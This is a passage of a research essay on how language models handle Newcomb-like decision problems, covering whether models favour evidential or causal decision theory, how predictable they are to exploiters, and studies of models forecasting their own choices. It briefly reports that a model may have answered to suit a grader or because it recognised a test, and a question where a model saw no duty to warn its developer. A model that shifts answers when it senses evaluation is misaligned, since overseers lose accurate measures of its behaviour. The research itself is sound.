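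A language model might do this by leaving a log of its own choices unopened, asking the user not to paste it, or accepting a smaller prize for a version of the task without the log. Demski noticed a similar precaution in the scandal case, where an EDT agent that knew about the researcher in advance would send the researcher's e-mails straight to spam. He thought this was odd, but less odd than paying.

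Refusing information isn't always a mistake. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, seeing one past choice was enough to end cooperation between sampling copies, so two copies that don't read the record of past choices can do better than two that do. Wells notes that Patrick Maher showed in 1990 that CDT agents, like EDT agents, sometimes turn down free evidence.

Isaacs and Levinstein think that agents who avoid information to prevent a worse choice later have at least some excuse, so they designed a grimmer case without that excuse. A prisoner's captors have tossed a coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a lamp shows red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. When he sees red, he may pay $1 to make the lamp show red in any later round. The captors then erase his memory. He is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees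 red.

If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, the light he sees may be one he rigged earlier, so it is weaker evidence. In a version that avoids disputes about how to reason after memory loss, paying lowers the probability of torture to 86.7%. An EDT agent pays, even though paying doesn't change how the coin landed.

The prisoner can't use the tickle defence, because no predictor has read his motives. The only prediction in the case is his own, and it is accurate. If he thought his two choices were unrelated, he would not treat paying now as evidence of whether he had already rigged the lamp, and he would keep his dollar. He is like a language model that answers in separate sessions without memory and assigns a high probability to answering the same way in each.

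### How predictable language models are

A limited literature search found no experiment that put the adversarial offer or XOR blackmail to a language model. The closest evidence is from *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), which had six models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. A player avoids exploitation by choosing at random with the right probabilities.

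The models were easy to predict. When the payoffs gave the matching player no reason to favour either action, models that reasoned before answering nearly always chose the action listed first in the prompt. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies, and three commercial models did so in 348 to 355 of 360. The two boxes in the adversarial offer are just as evenly matched. If this habit carried over, a seller could leave the first-listed box empty and correctly predict the model's choice about 97% of the time, and each purchase would cost the model at least $0.90 on average. Foster's results don't show whether a model would buy a box at all, because his game had no option to decline.

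Even when the models had a tool for drawing random numbers, an informed opponent could earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of them. The gain was indistinguishable from zero against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which used the tool in most of their decisions.

Knowing the right strategy didn't make the models follow it. Foster read 16 of Gemma 4's replies, and in every one the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. Seeing their own past choices didn't make the models random either. In another task, Foster told them to choose each of two letters with probability one half and showed them a record of their earlier choices. Five of the six models then picked each letter about half the time, but they switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. An opponent with the same record could have predicted a switch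 each time and usually been right. The task had no opponent, so it is unknown how much one would have gained from this pattern.

### Which kinds of self-knowledge change the loss

The effect of self-knowledge depends on what the other party predicted. If the predictor has read only the agent's general disposition, an EDT agent that is nearly certain of its disposition can no longer treat its act as evidence, so it stops paying. If the predictor forecasts the act itself, the same knowledge makes no difference to an EDT agent facing XOR blackmail. It also doesn't change the average loss of a CDT agent that buys a box, unless the agent can use its forecast to opt out cheaply or to randomise in a way the seller can't predict.

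Self-knowledge increases an agent's losses in a smaller set of cases. Accurate self-knowledge does this to an EDT agent in three situations. In the first, the agent is fairly sure that it refuses demands and then receives one. In the second, it can foresee that seeing its own record would change its choice, and someone charges to withhold that record. In the third, it is confident that it acts the same way on separate occasions that it can't remember. An agent's false beliefs about itself are more dangerous because an adversary can choose them, but the cosmic ray problem suggests that an agent with ordinary doubts about itself is hard to trap this way.

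These results don't support the view that self-knowledge generally makes a model easier to exploit. An opponent usually profits from what it knows about the model, and the model can't see or reduce that knowledge by introspecting. Developers who want to protect a model from such offers would probably do better to give it a source of randomness, or a standing policy of declining them, than to withhold facts about how it behaves.

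## The view that models are merely inconsistent

The causal, evidential and exploitation views assume that a model treats its own acts as evidence in some settled way, so better self-knowledge should have a predictable effect on its choices. On the inconsistency view, models have no settled way of doing this. A model may take one box in one conversation and both in the next because one sentence of the prompt has changed. Telling a model how it usually chooses might then change its answer, but so might adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt, and no decision theory would explain either change.

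People who call a model inconsistent can mean any of three things. The model might change its verdict when only the wording of a problem changes. It might give verdicts that contradict the decision theory it endorses, for example by favouring FDT and then taking both boxes. Or its choices might contradict its own stated probabilities. For example, a model told to bet on rain whenever rain is more likely than not might put the chance of rain at 80% and still not bet.

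These failures would spoil an experiment on self-knowledge in different ways. If verdicts depend on wording, a record of past choices may change the answer just because it adds text to the prompt. If a model doesn't follow the theory it endorses, the endorsement won't predict how it reacts to the record. And if its choices don't follow its stated probabilities, the record may change its estimate of what its copy will do without changing its own choice.

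### Models' answers to Newcomb's problem

Models give uniform answers to Newcomb's problem itself. For the June 2025 post *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, the blogger jacktlab asked nine models whether they would take one box or two. All nine chose one box, although Mistral Small did so only when pressed. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal survey from early 2026, put the problem to seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, and all seven chose one box.

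If each model had chosen its answer by tossing a fair coin, the probability of 16 one-box answers in a row would be about 1 in 65,000. The models probably learned from much of the same text, so their answers aren't independent, but they clearly aren't random either. However, both surveys asked about a famous puzzle by name. A model could have a fixed answer to that puzzle without any general way of treating its acts as evidence.

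Some explanations did refer to the model's own nature. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it was deterministic, so a predictor with a model of its reasoning would foresee its choice. A commenter on the 2026 survey suggested that models in general choose one box because they know they are predictable. The survey's author replied that nearly all models run with some randomness. Still, DeepSeek-R1 used a belief about itself as a reason to take one box, which is the direction the evidential view predicts.

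jacktlab also ran a small pilot in which cooperating in the twin prisoner's dilemma was less popular than one-boxing, and asked whether the models' reasoning about such problems was shallow. The two answers needn't conflict, because an EDT agent needs a much larger evidential gap to cooperate than to take one box.

The 2026 survey also asked about the smoking lesion. Qwen3-Max declined to answer because the question asked for its "personal" view. The other six models chose to smoke, and all but Kimi K2.5 did so with very high confidence. FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking. So does EDT for an agent that accepts the tickle defence, provided that Newcomb's predictor forecasts the act itself. The two choices look inconsistent if one expects a model to follow the simplest version of EDT, which recommends not smoking.

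### Reducing the prize to $1,001

The same survey asked the models whether their answer would change if the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes. Gemini 3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed with one box, though Gemini 3 became much less confident.

DeepSeek assumed a predictor with 99% accuracy and calculated the expected values as follows:

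One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

This arithmetic is correct. The two values are equal at an accuracy of 2001/2002, or about 99.95%, and one-boxing is better only above that. The threshold for the evidential gap has risen from 0.001 to 0.999, while a 99% accurate predictor provides a gap of 0.98. DeepSeek therefore changed its answer when EDT implies it should.

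Grok calculated about the same two values and still chose one box. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* interprets this as the more principled response because a model whose answer depends on the size of the prize wasn't reasoning from principle. But EDT is a principle about expected payoffs, so its advice should depend on the size of the prize. At 99% accuracy, CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking both boxes, so none of them supports Grok's answer.

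Claude Opus 4.5 instead assumed that the predictor never errs, so it compared $1,001 for one box with $1,000 for both. It admitted that two-boxing felt more tempting at the lower stakes, but called this feeling a mistake. The feeling is correct for an agent that thinks the predictor errs even once in a thousand cases. The follow-up question didn't specify the predictor's accuracy, so Claude and DeepSeek may each have correctly solved a different problem.

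Brian Tomasik, who had suggested the $1,001 version in a comment on an earlier poll, thought people might also switch because they are unsure which decision theory is right. Suppose an agent gives probability *c* to EDT and 1 − *c* to CDT, and the predictor is perfect. With $1,000,000 at stake, taking one box is $999,000 better according to EDT and $1,000 worse according to CDT. If the agent weighs these amounts by its confidence in each theory, it takes one box when *c* is above 0.001. With $1,001 at stake, taking one box is only $1 better according to EDT and still $1,000 worse according to CDT, so *c* must be above 0.999.

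These are the same thresholds that the evidential gap must exceed for a committed EDT agent. A model might therefore switch because it doubts the predictor or because it doubts EDT, and we can't tell which from its choices in the two problems. The difference matters for experiments on self-knowledge because a fact about the model's disposition should change the gap but not the model's confidence in EDT.

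The survey is too small to support much more than this. Its author described it as an exploration and had only a few conversations with each model. ChatGPT produced two responses to the same follow-up, and they differed on whether it was more confident in its answer to Newcomb's problem or to an unrelated puzzle. Also, a model that could see in the follow-up that it had just chosen one box may have repeated the choice to be consistent.

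### Answers that depend on the wording

An informal benchmark of philosophical questions provides a clearer example of dependence on wording. Claude Fable took both boxes under the default prompt, but took one box when the prompt told it to ignore philosophers' consensus and think about its own position. The instruction does not change the boxes or the predictor, so no decision theory gives a reason to switch.

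However, Fable may have interpreted the prompts as different questions. Specialists in decision theory mostly favour taking two boxes, so Fable could have been reporting expert opinion in its default answer and giving its own choice in the other. If so, its answers follow a rule, but an experimenter who used only the default prompt would be measuring Fable's beliefs about what philosophers think.

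*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives more systematic evidence from ordinary decisions under uncertainty. It measures the probability at which a model switches from one act to another and compares this threshold across several framings of the same decision. In weaker models, the threshold differed systematically between framings that should have been equivalent. Still, an underlying degree of belief could explain how even these models' actions varied. The study doesn't call the differences irrational, since a model that is more cautious when the prompt describes a bet might be averse to risk.

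Self-knowledge can have a consistent effect that looks inconsistent if a model's threshold for cooperating depends on how the prompt is framed. In an earlier example, an agent's evidential gap with its copy fell from 0.83 to 0.45 when it saw one of its own past choices. Suppose a model cooperates above a gap of 0.3 when the prompt describes market stalls, but only above 0.7 when it describes an abstract game. Seeing the past choice would reduce the gap by the same amount in both versions, but the model would still cooperate in the market and would switch to defecting in the game. Researchers who used only the market version would conclude that self-knowledge has no effect, while those who used only the game would conclude that it ends cooperation.

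Framing effects of this kind are therefore weak evidence that models are merely inconsistent. That view holds only if their thresholds change unpredictably or their choices don't depend on their beliefs at all.

### DTBench and the theories that models endorse

A collection of unfamiliar problems is a better test of whether a model follows a theory. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes one such collection, DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark). It has 407 multiple-choice questions on capability, which measure how well a model can reason about predictors and copies, including what a given theory recommends. Another 130 questions, on attitudes, measure which recommendation the model itself prefers. Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and Emery Cooper independently checked them.

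According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, random guessing would score 40% on the capability questions. Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of them correctly. The attitude questions have no correct answers, so researchers report how often a model picks the option that EDT recommends.

Kundu and colleagues measured how alike two models are using a set of Newcomb-like questions, which includes capability questions and attitude questions. In one capability question, Alice is about to face a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, and the model must decide whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask. The mask would stop her from seeing what is in the boxes, so buying it would be much like the EDT agent's choice to pay not to look. One attitude question describes a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies in which one copy moves first but the other can't observe the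 move.

The attitude score doesn't separate EDT from FDT well, because the two theories give the same answer to nearly all the questions. The benchmark includes few problems like the smoking lesion, since defenders of EDT dispute what EDT recommends in them. It includes some problems like XOR blackmail, where FDT recommends refusing to pay and ordinary EDT recommends paying. A model that usually picks the EDT answer and says it prefers FDT therefore isn't contradicting itself.

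Some of the attitude questions also involve more than decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's training method will produce an agent that follows CDT more than EDT, and the model must say whether the assistant has to warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 said no in all four runs. This counts as a causal answer, but a model could prefer EDT and still see no duty to warn.

The benchmark's makers looked at the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't always give the EDT answer. There were 17, not counting mixed questions like the one about the programmer. FDT and ordinary EDT disagree on two of them, and another two were unclear or mentioned EDT by name. The makers judged that EDT and FDT agree on the remaining 13, a tenth of all the attitude questions, so neither theory can explain why Opus 4.7 gave the causal answer to these.

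One of the 13 was a disguised smoking lesion, in which Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of abstaining, although FDT and EDT with the tickle defence both recommend the equivalent of smoking. The answer can count as causal only if CDT also recommends abstaining, as it does in Treutlein's version of the robot example, where a robot doesn't know its own type. All the models that answered the standard smoking lesion in the 2026 survey, including the older Opus 4.5, chose to smoke. Models may have learned the usual answer to the named problem without being able to apply the reasoning behind it when the details change. The survey didn't include Opus 4.7 or this version of the problem, so the comparison is only suggestive.

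Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives evidence of greater consistency. Anthropic studied 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 had worked out what FDT or a closely related theory recommends before answering an attitude question. In 90 of them, Mythos 5 concluded that FDT and EDT recommend the same answer, and it chose that answer every time. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT recommends the same answer as CDT and a different one from EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. In total, it followed its own account of FDT in 100 of the 102 transcripts.

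This result is limited because Anthropic had no expert labels for what FDT recommends, so Mythos 5 could have settled on an answer first and then concluded that FDT supported it. The 102 transcripts also include only cases in which the model thought about FDT explicitly, which it did most of the time at the highest effort setting, so they don't show what it does when it answers without considering any theory.

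In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, named FDT as the correct theory in 100 of 100 samples, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FDT recommends taking one box, so Fable contradicts itself if it endorses FDT but takes both boxes by default. But the informal benchmark and the note on Kimi used different prompts, and there is no contradiction if Fable was reporting philosophers' opinion in one and its own in the other. The evidence so far suggests that strong models follow the theory they endorse when they reason about it at length, but may not when a prompt leads them to answer in another way.

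### Stated probabilities and choices

A model could also follow EDT but apply it to incoherent beliefs. If its probabilities are inconsistent with one another, self-knowledge can't change the evidential gap in an orderly way.

Cooper and colleagues test this kind of coherence with a dataset called ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains). For example, they ask one instance of a model for the probability of A and another instance for the probability of A and B. For the answers to be coherent, the second probability can't be higher than the first. Other items ask the model to rank its preferences. ACCoRD contains almost 14,000 consistency constraints of 18 types. Models wrote all of them, an automated system checked them, and the researchers then approved 567 by hand.

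A similar test would work for beliefs about a copy. Suppose a model puts the probability that its copy cooperates at 0.9 if the model cooperates and at 0.8 if the model defects. To be consistent, its overall probability that the copy cooperates must be between 0.8 and 0.9. If another instance of the model puts that overall probability at 0.6, the first two answers don't give a reliable estimate of the gap between the conditional probabilities.

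Cooper and colleagues report that even the best models score well below perfect consistency on ACCoRD, although the same models score close to the maximum on DTBench's capability questions. Strong models are better at working out what a decision theory recommends than at keeping their own beliefs and preferences consistent. ACCoRD covers conceptual questions in general, so its scores don't show how coherent models are about predictors and copies specifically.

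*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test of whether stated probabilities could be the beliefs that drive a model's choices. If they are, the model's action should carry no further information about what is true among cases with the same stated probability. In the terms of the tickle defence, the belief should screen off the action from the outcome. Suppose a model assigns each of 100 patients a 60% chance of infection. If it recommends treatment much more often for the patients who turn out to be infected than for the others, its choices must depend on information that the 60% figure leaves out.

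Researchers can't apply this test directly to Newcomb's problem, because even an agent that acted perfectly on its stated probabilities would fail the test if the predictor forecast the act itself. They could instead use the test on ordinary bets to check whether a model's stated probabilities guide its choices, then study the same model's choices in Newcomb-like problems.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* finds that capable models' stated probabilities are informative about the facts. Their actions may still not follow from the stated probability and the decision rule in the prompt. The paper explains this by suggesting that a model doesn't necessarily retrieve the probability and apply the rule to it when it chooses. Measuring self-knowledge only by asking questions is therefore risky, because a model might report a smaller evidential gap after reading its record and then act on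 a belief that the record didn't change.

Models can also misstate the probabilities of their own choices. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) simulates consumer demand and compares the purchase probabilities a model states with those implied by its choices. The two produced markedly different demand curves. One suggested explanation is that models can't put their choice probabilities into words, just as people can't say exactly how strong their preferences are. Such a model could still have a stable disposition, and a researcher could still tell it what that disposition is.

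### The link between capability and attitudes

Models that understand decision theory better choose the EDT answer to DTBench's attitude questions more often, which would not be expected if their answers were noise. Oesterheld and his collaborators first reported this pattern in 2024, and Anthropic found it in its own models. When Anthropic let a model use more computation before answering, both its capability and its agreement with EDT rose.

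In more recent results from DTBench's makers, the correlation between capability and preference against CDT is about 0.8 across all models, 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. Squaring these figures shows that capability statistically accounts for about 64% of the variation in attitudes across all models, 94% among Anthropic's and 30% among OpenAI's. Leaving out Anthropic's models only lowers the overall correlation to 0.78, so they aren't responsible for the general pattern.

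Attitudes also correlated with scores on TextArena, a set of games for language models, at 0.95 for Anthropic's models and 0.44 for OpenAI's. Comparisons between effort settings instead of models were too noisy to interpret, because extra effort barely improved the capability scores.

A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, gives independent evidence that the preference for EDT isn't tied to one familiar scenario. It analyzes 5,760 answers from 15 models to 64 Newcomb-like problems that varied in type, topic and payoffs. On average, the models supported EDT's recommendation 84% of the time.

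It is unclear whether newer models continue the trend, because Anthropic hasn't published this test for every release. The contents lists of its 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 (May), Claude Opus 5 (July), and Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) include no decision-theory evaluation.

### Skill, training text and deference

Capability could correlate with picking the EDT answer even if all models leaned towards EDT equally, because weaker models might fail to work out which option EDT recommends. Suppose a model understands a question with probability *k* and then picks the EDT answer, and otherwise guesses between two options. It picks the EDT answer 60% of the time if *k* is 0.2 and 95% of the time if *k* is 0.9, although its attitude is the same in both cases.

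The DTBench paper tests this explanation with groups of questions about the same scenario. It checks whether a model's overall capability still predicts its attitude after accounting for how well the model answered the capability questions about that scenario. Overall capability still predicts attitude, which suggests that attitudes change with capability. The test isn't conclusive, because a handful of questions can only measure a model's understanding of a scenario imprecisely. Overall capability could add to the prediction just by making up for that imprecision.

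Models could also prefer EDT because they understand CDT poorly. In the Latvian thesis, models answered 93.8% of questions about EDT correctly but only 48.7% of questions about CDT. A model that can't tell what CDT recommends can hardly choose it consistently. However, this doesn't explain the preferences of the best models. Fable 5 makes almost no mistakes on DTBench's capability questions and still prefers FDT to CDT.

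Training text is another possible source of the preference for one box, though most academic philosophy would push models towards two. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 39% of philosophers favoured two boxes and 31% one. The figures were 73% and 20% among decision theorists, and 47% and 25% among philosophers of language. On the forum LessWrong, by contrast, a 2013 survey found 63% for one box and 7% for two.

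In a 2025 discussion of *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* on that forum, a commenter noticed that some models called the predictor "Omega", a name common on LessWrong but rare among philosophers. Someone replied that if models had learned their answer there, it was surprising that none of them mentioned FDT. Mythos 5 now mentions FDT in most of its answers to attitude questions at the highest effort setting, which is consistent with forum text having influenced it.

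One of Mythos 5's published transcripts shows this influence directly. The question was whether an agent should pay in a company scandal with the same payoffs as Fallenstein's example. Mythos 5 worked out that EDT pays while CDT and FDT refuse. It then identified the problem as XOR blackmail, recalled that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend refusing, and wrote that the expected answer was no. It may have recommended refusing because it found the argument convincing, remembered the published answer, or thought a grader wanted that answer. Since the question was about an imagined agent, the transcript doesn't show whether Mythos 5 would pay if it received such a demand itself.

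Memory of published answers can't account for all the DTBench results, since most of the questions are original and a model has to apply what it has learned to new cases. If it does so reliably, it has a settled way of treating its acts as evidence, even if it learned this from a forum. The source matters more for how long the attitude lasts. Reward training changed Kimi K2.6's stated views, so an attitude learned from text may not survive later training.

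Deference is harder to rule out. Fable switched its answer when told to ignore philosophers, which suggests that its default answer depends on what experts think. Anthropic also acknowledges that Mythos 5 may have answered as it did partly because it recognised a test. A model that defers would answer consistently as long as it had the same authority in mind. But a record of its past choices might then influence it for the wrong reason, because it could take the record as a hint about which answer the researcher expected.

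The near-perfect correlation among Anthropic's models can't show which of these explanations is right. Attitudes in the company's flagship models correlate as strongly with release date as with capability (0.97 for both). Any steady change over the same period, such as more decision theory in the training text or more training to reason at length, would produce the same pattern.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

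The link with capability shows that models' average attitudes are orderly, but individual answers may still be unreliable. If a model picked the EDT answer with probability 0.85 on every attitude question, independently each time, its score over 130 questions would have a standard error of only about 3 percentage points, so it would look stable from one run to the next. But the model would give different answers to two equivalent wordings of the same question about 26% of the time.

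This is compatible with a weaker version of the inconsistency view, in which models lean towards the evidential answer but don't give it reliably. Opus 4.7's 13 unexplained causal answers fit this description. If researchers studying self-knowledge added a record of past choices to each prompt, about a quarter of this model's answers would change even if the record had no effect. These changes would roughly cancel out, so the researchers would need to look for a shift in the overall share of evidential answers.

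## How well models predict their own choices

The four views all concern what happens when a model gets better at predicting itself, so it matters how well models already do this. Researchers measure how accurately a model predicts its own choices and whether it has privileged access, meaning it can predict them better than an outsider with the same information could. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates privileged access with hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without observing their own behaviour. Privileged access matters most on the exploitation view, because without it a well-informed opponent could predict the model's choices as well as the model can.

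### Training a model to forecast its own answers

Most later work builds on an experiment by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. The researchers asked models to predict properties of the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers would ask it for the second character of the answer it would give, and the correct prediction would be "u". They asked for a property because a model asked for the answer itself could just respond to the original prompt. They didn't let the models reason in writing before predicting.

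Without special training, the models predicted their own choices about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on about 30,000 examples of correct predictions. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on types of prompt it hadn't seen in this training.

To test for privileged access, they trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour.

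| Model whose answers are forecast | Accuracy of its own forecasts | Accuracy of the other model's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own choices better than the other model did, so the advantage can't be due to one of them being more capable. More examples didn't remove the advantage, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. However, the weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

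Binder and colleagues also tested whether models could forecast the probabilities of their own answers. If a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should forecast a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". On a task of this kind, training reduced the average error in Llama's forecasts of itself from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Training GPT-4o and Llama to forecast each other reduced the error much less, to 21.3 points. This result is the most relevant to Newcomb-like problems because dispositions are also probabilities.

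Binder and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts would follow a change in behaviour. They trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it answered other prompts too, but gave it no new examples of forecasts. On prompts where its answer had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. GPT-4o therefore wasn't just repeating memorised facts about itself, although most of these forecasts were still wrong.

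The models were bad at predicting properties of long answers, such as whether a film review they wrote would be positive or what they would name a story's main character. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. The training also didn't clearly help models on an existing test of coordination between copies, the ability most relevant to the twin prisoner's dilemma.

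### Simulating the answer and reading it off

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own answers by *self-simulation*, in which it internally computes the answer it would give, then works out the property the question asks about. This would explain why models can predict a single word but not a review, since a model can't compute a whole review before writing its first word.

If this is right, a model can forecast its answer without general knowledge of its habits, by running most of the computation that would produce the answer. The forecast can still be useful in a dilemma, but it is only one sample from the model's disposition. If an EDT model treated this simulated choice as a separate draw, it would provide as much evidence as one past choice, which was enough to end cooperation in the earlier example of sampling copies.

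Self-simulation should work least well when a choice depends on long reasoning, as it often does in Newcomb's problem. Naphade and colleagues tested this with two-option ethical dilemmas. They compared the choices a model made after reasoning with its forecasts of those choices, which it made without reasoning. They also asked the model to choose immediately, to see whether its forecasts matched its reasoned choices better than its immediate choices did.

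GPT 5.2's forecast was much closer, so the model had some information about what it would choose after reasoning, even when this differed from its immediate choice. Across the ten models in the main comparison, scores on the dilemmas ranged only from 54% to 70%. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest, ahead of newer models such as Gemini 3 Flash. These scores compare forecast and actual probabilities, so a score of 70% doesn't mean that a model correctly forecast seven choices in ten.

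Naphade and colleagues also found that models predict their own responses better than other models predict them. If there were no real advantage, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.021). But this result combines the dilemmas with other tasks, such as predicting a particular word of an answer, so it doesn't establish an advantage in the dilemmas alone.

An analysis of Qwen3-32B's internals found that the model spread its attention over more of the dilemma's text when forecasting its choice than when choosing immediately. Copying the forecasting attention pattern into a run where the model chose immediately reproduced 23.9% of the change that forecasting made to its answer. Asking for a forecast may therefore change the answer partly by making the model process the dilemma more broadly, rather than by drawing on stored information about itself.

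### Similar models can forecast each other

A model could also appear to have privileged access just because it is more similar to itself than to any other model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes this objection by Song and colleagues, who found that models were better at predicting models more similar to them. After accounting for similarity, they found that models had no extra advantage in predicting themselves.

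*Agentic Large Language Models* reports a test of models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. A model's stated judgements matched the probabilities it assigned to sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Binder and colleagues tested different behaviour and trained their models to forecast it, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

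A model can also learn about itself from evidence that anyone could use. For example, after writing some text, a model can sometimes correctly state its *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that another model can infer the temperature just as accurately from the same prompt and text.

These objections weaken the case for privileged access, but they matter less for the causal and evidential views. The evidential gap doesn't depend on where a forecast comes from. Similarity may also help a model forecast its copy, which has the same weights. An opponent who can use a closely related model as a predictor gets the same advantage.

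### Stating the reasons for a choice

A model might also predict its choices by knowing what it values. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Interpretability* by having models choose products for invented characters, a design that Atkinson and colleagues later used. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on examples of the characters' choices, then asked the models how heavily each attribute counted.

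The weights the models stated correlated with the weights that guided their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which hadn't learned these preferences, stated weights that correlated with those same choice weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people like couldn't explain the result.

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report the correct weights for half the characters. On the other half, the correlations between stated and actual weights rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers hadn't trained into them. When the models chose for new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation reported for people on similar tasks is about 0.80.

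As a rough estimate, if the attributes of the two options vary independently and the weights average zero, stated weights that correlate with the actual weights at *r* should predict the right choice with a probability of about 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, which is 68% at *r* = 0.54 and 77% at *r* = 0.74. Training makes a clear difference, but a model relying on its stated weights would still mispredict nearly a quarter of its choices. It would probably do worse when the options are close, because a small error in one weight can then reverse the predicted choice.

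Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected. Training a model to act on a preference might also teach it to describe that preference. Naphade and colleagues provide some evidence that this can happen. They trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words. The model then got better at predicting its first word when asked, although this training included no such questions.

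### Acting on a forecast of oneself

The four views concern how models use self-knowledge, so none of them would correctly predict the behavior of a model that can describe itself but doesn't act on the description. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, designed two games in which models must use self-knowledge to do well.

In the Second Chance Game, a model answers a multiple-choice question for a second time. It is told that its first answer was wrong but isn't shown that answer. To do well, it must work out which option it probably chose and pick a different one. Ackerman compared the results with those from a version in which the model is told that its first answer was lost, because rewording the prompt can by itself change some answers.

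Many models changed their answers more often after being told they were wrong. But a model could do this without forecasting itself, so Ackerman tested three other explanations:

- If a model were choosing at random, it would do no better than chance on questions it had previously answered wrongly.
- If it were picking implausible options, it would seldom pick the option that had been its second choice.
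- If it were making its choice noisier, its probabilities would be more evenly spread than before.

Ackerman (2026) reported that only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed, on both sets of questions, self-modelling that none of these explanations could account for. Some of the tests need a model's answer probabilities, which many companies don't provide, so other models might have the ability too.

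The effect was also small. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the games, estimates that models changed their answers at best a quarter as often as they should have. Ackerman later found that models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure of them. A person who could predict their own answers would probably change them more often when sure, because those answers would be the easiest to recognise and avoid.

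In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate. It does well if it keeps the questions it is likely to get right. Ackerman tested 17 models on four sets of questions and controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as question length. The correlation between choosing to answer and having previously answered correctly never exceeded 0.3. For models that provided probabilities, the correlation between their decisions and their earlier uncertainty reached nearly 0.5.

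Models seem to need separate skills to sense how sure they are of an answer and to know what the answer will be, and the second skill is rarer. The interim report compares having only the first to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. If the same were true of dilemmas, a model might know that it is strongly disposed towards one option without knowing which. Under EDT, this uncertainty favours cooperating with a copy. However, the games used factual and scientific questions, so it is only a possibility that the pattern extends to dilemmas.

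### Reports that bypass what they describe

A model's report about itself can be accurate even if the model hasn't examined what it is reporting. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, gives an example from earlier research on whether a model recognises a person or thing. The part of the model that determines whether it knows about something appears to work separately from the part that retrieves the information. The model's claim to know an answer can therefore be right most of the time but wrong whenever the two parts give different results.

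Lindsey distinguishes self-modelling (forecasting one's behaviour) from introspection (detecting one's internal states). He requires an introspective report to be *grounded*, meaning that it would change if the state it describes changed. To test this, he inserted the pattern of activity for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This is evidence of some real access to internal states, but the access fails too often for a model to rely on it.

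The tickle defence assumes that an agent knows the beliefs and desires that produce its choice, so it matters whether a model's self-reports are grounded in those states. If they aren't, the model might describe its usual disposition correctly but miss a change in its behaviour that a researcher caused with a new prompt.

Lindsey also describes an experiment by Laine and colleagues that is closer to decision theory. They gave models scenarios in which two decision rules applied equally well and asked them to predict which rule they would follow. All the models did only slightly better than chance. If this result holds for newer models, a model that reports following EDT or FDT in general may not be able to predict which rule it will use in an ambiguous case.

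### Newer models and general knowledge about AI

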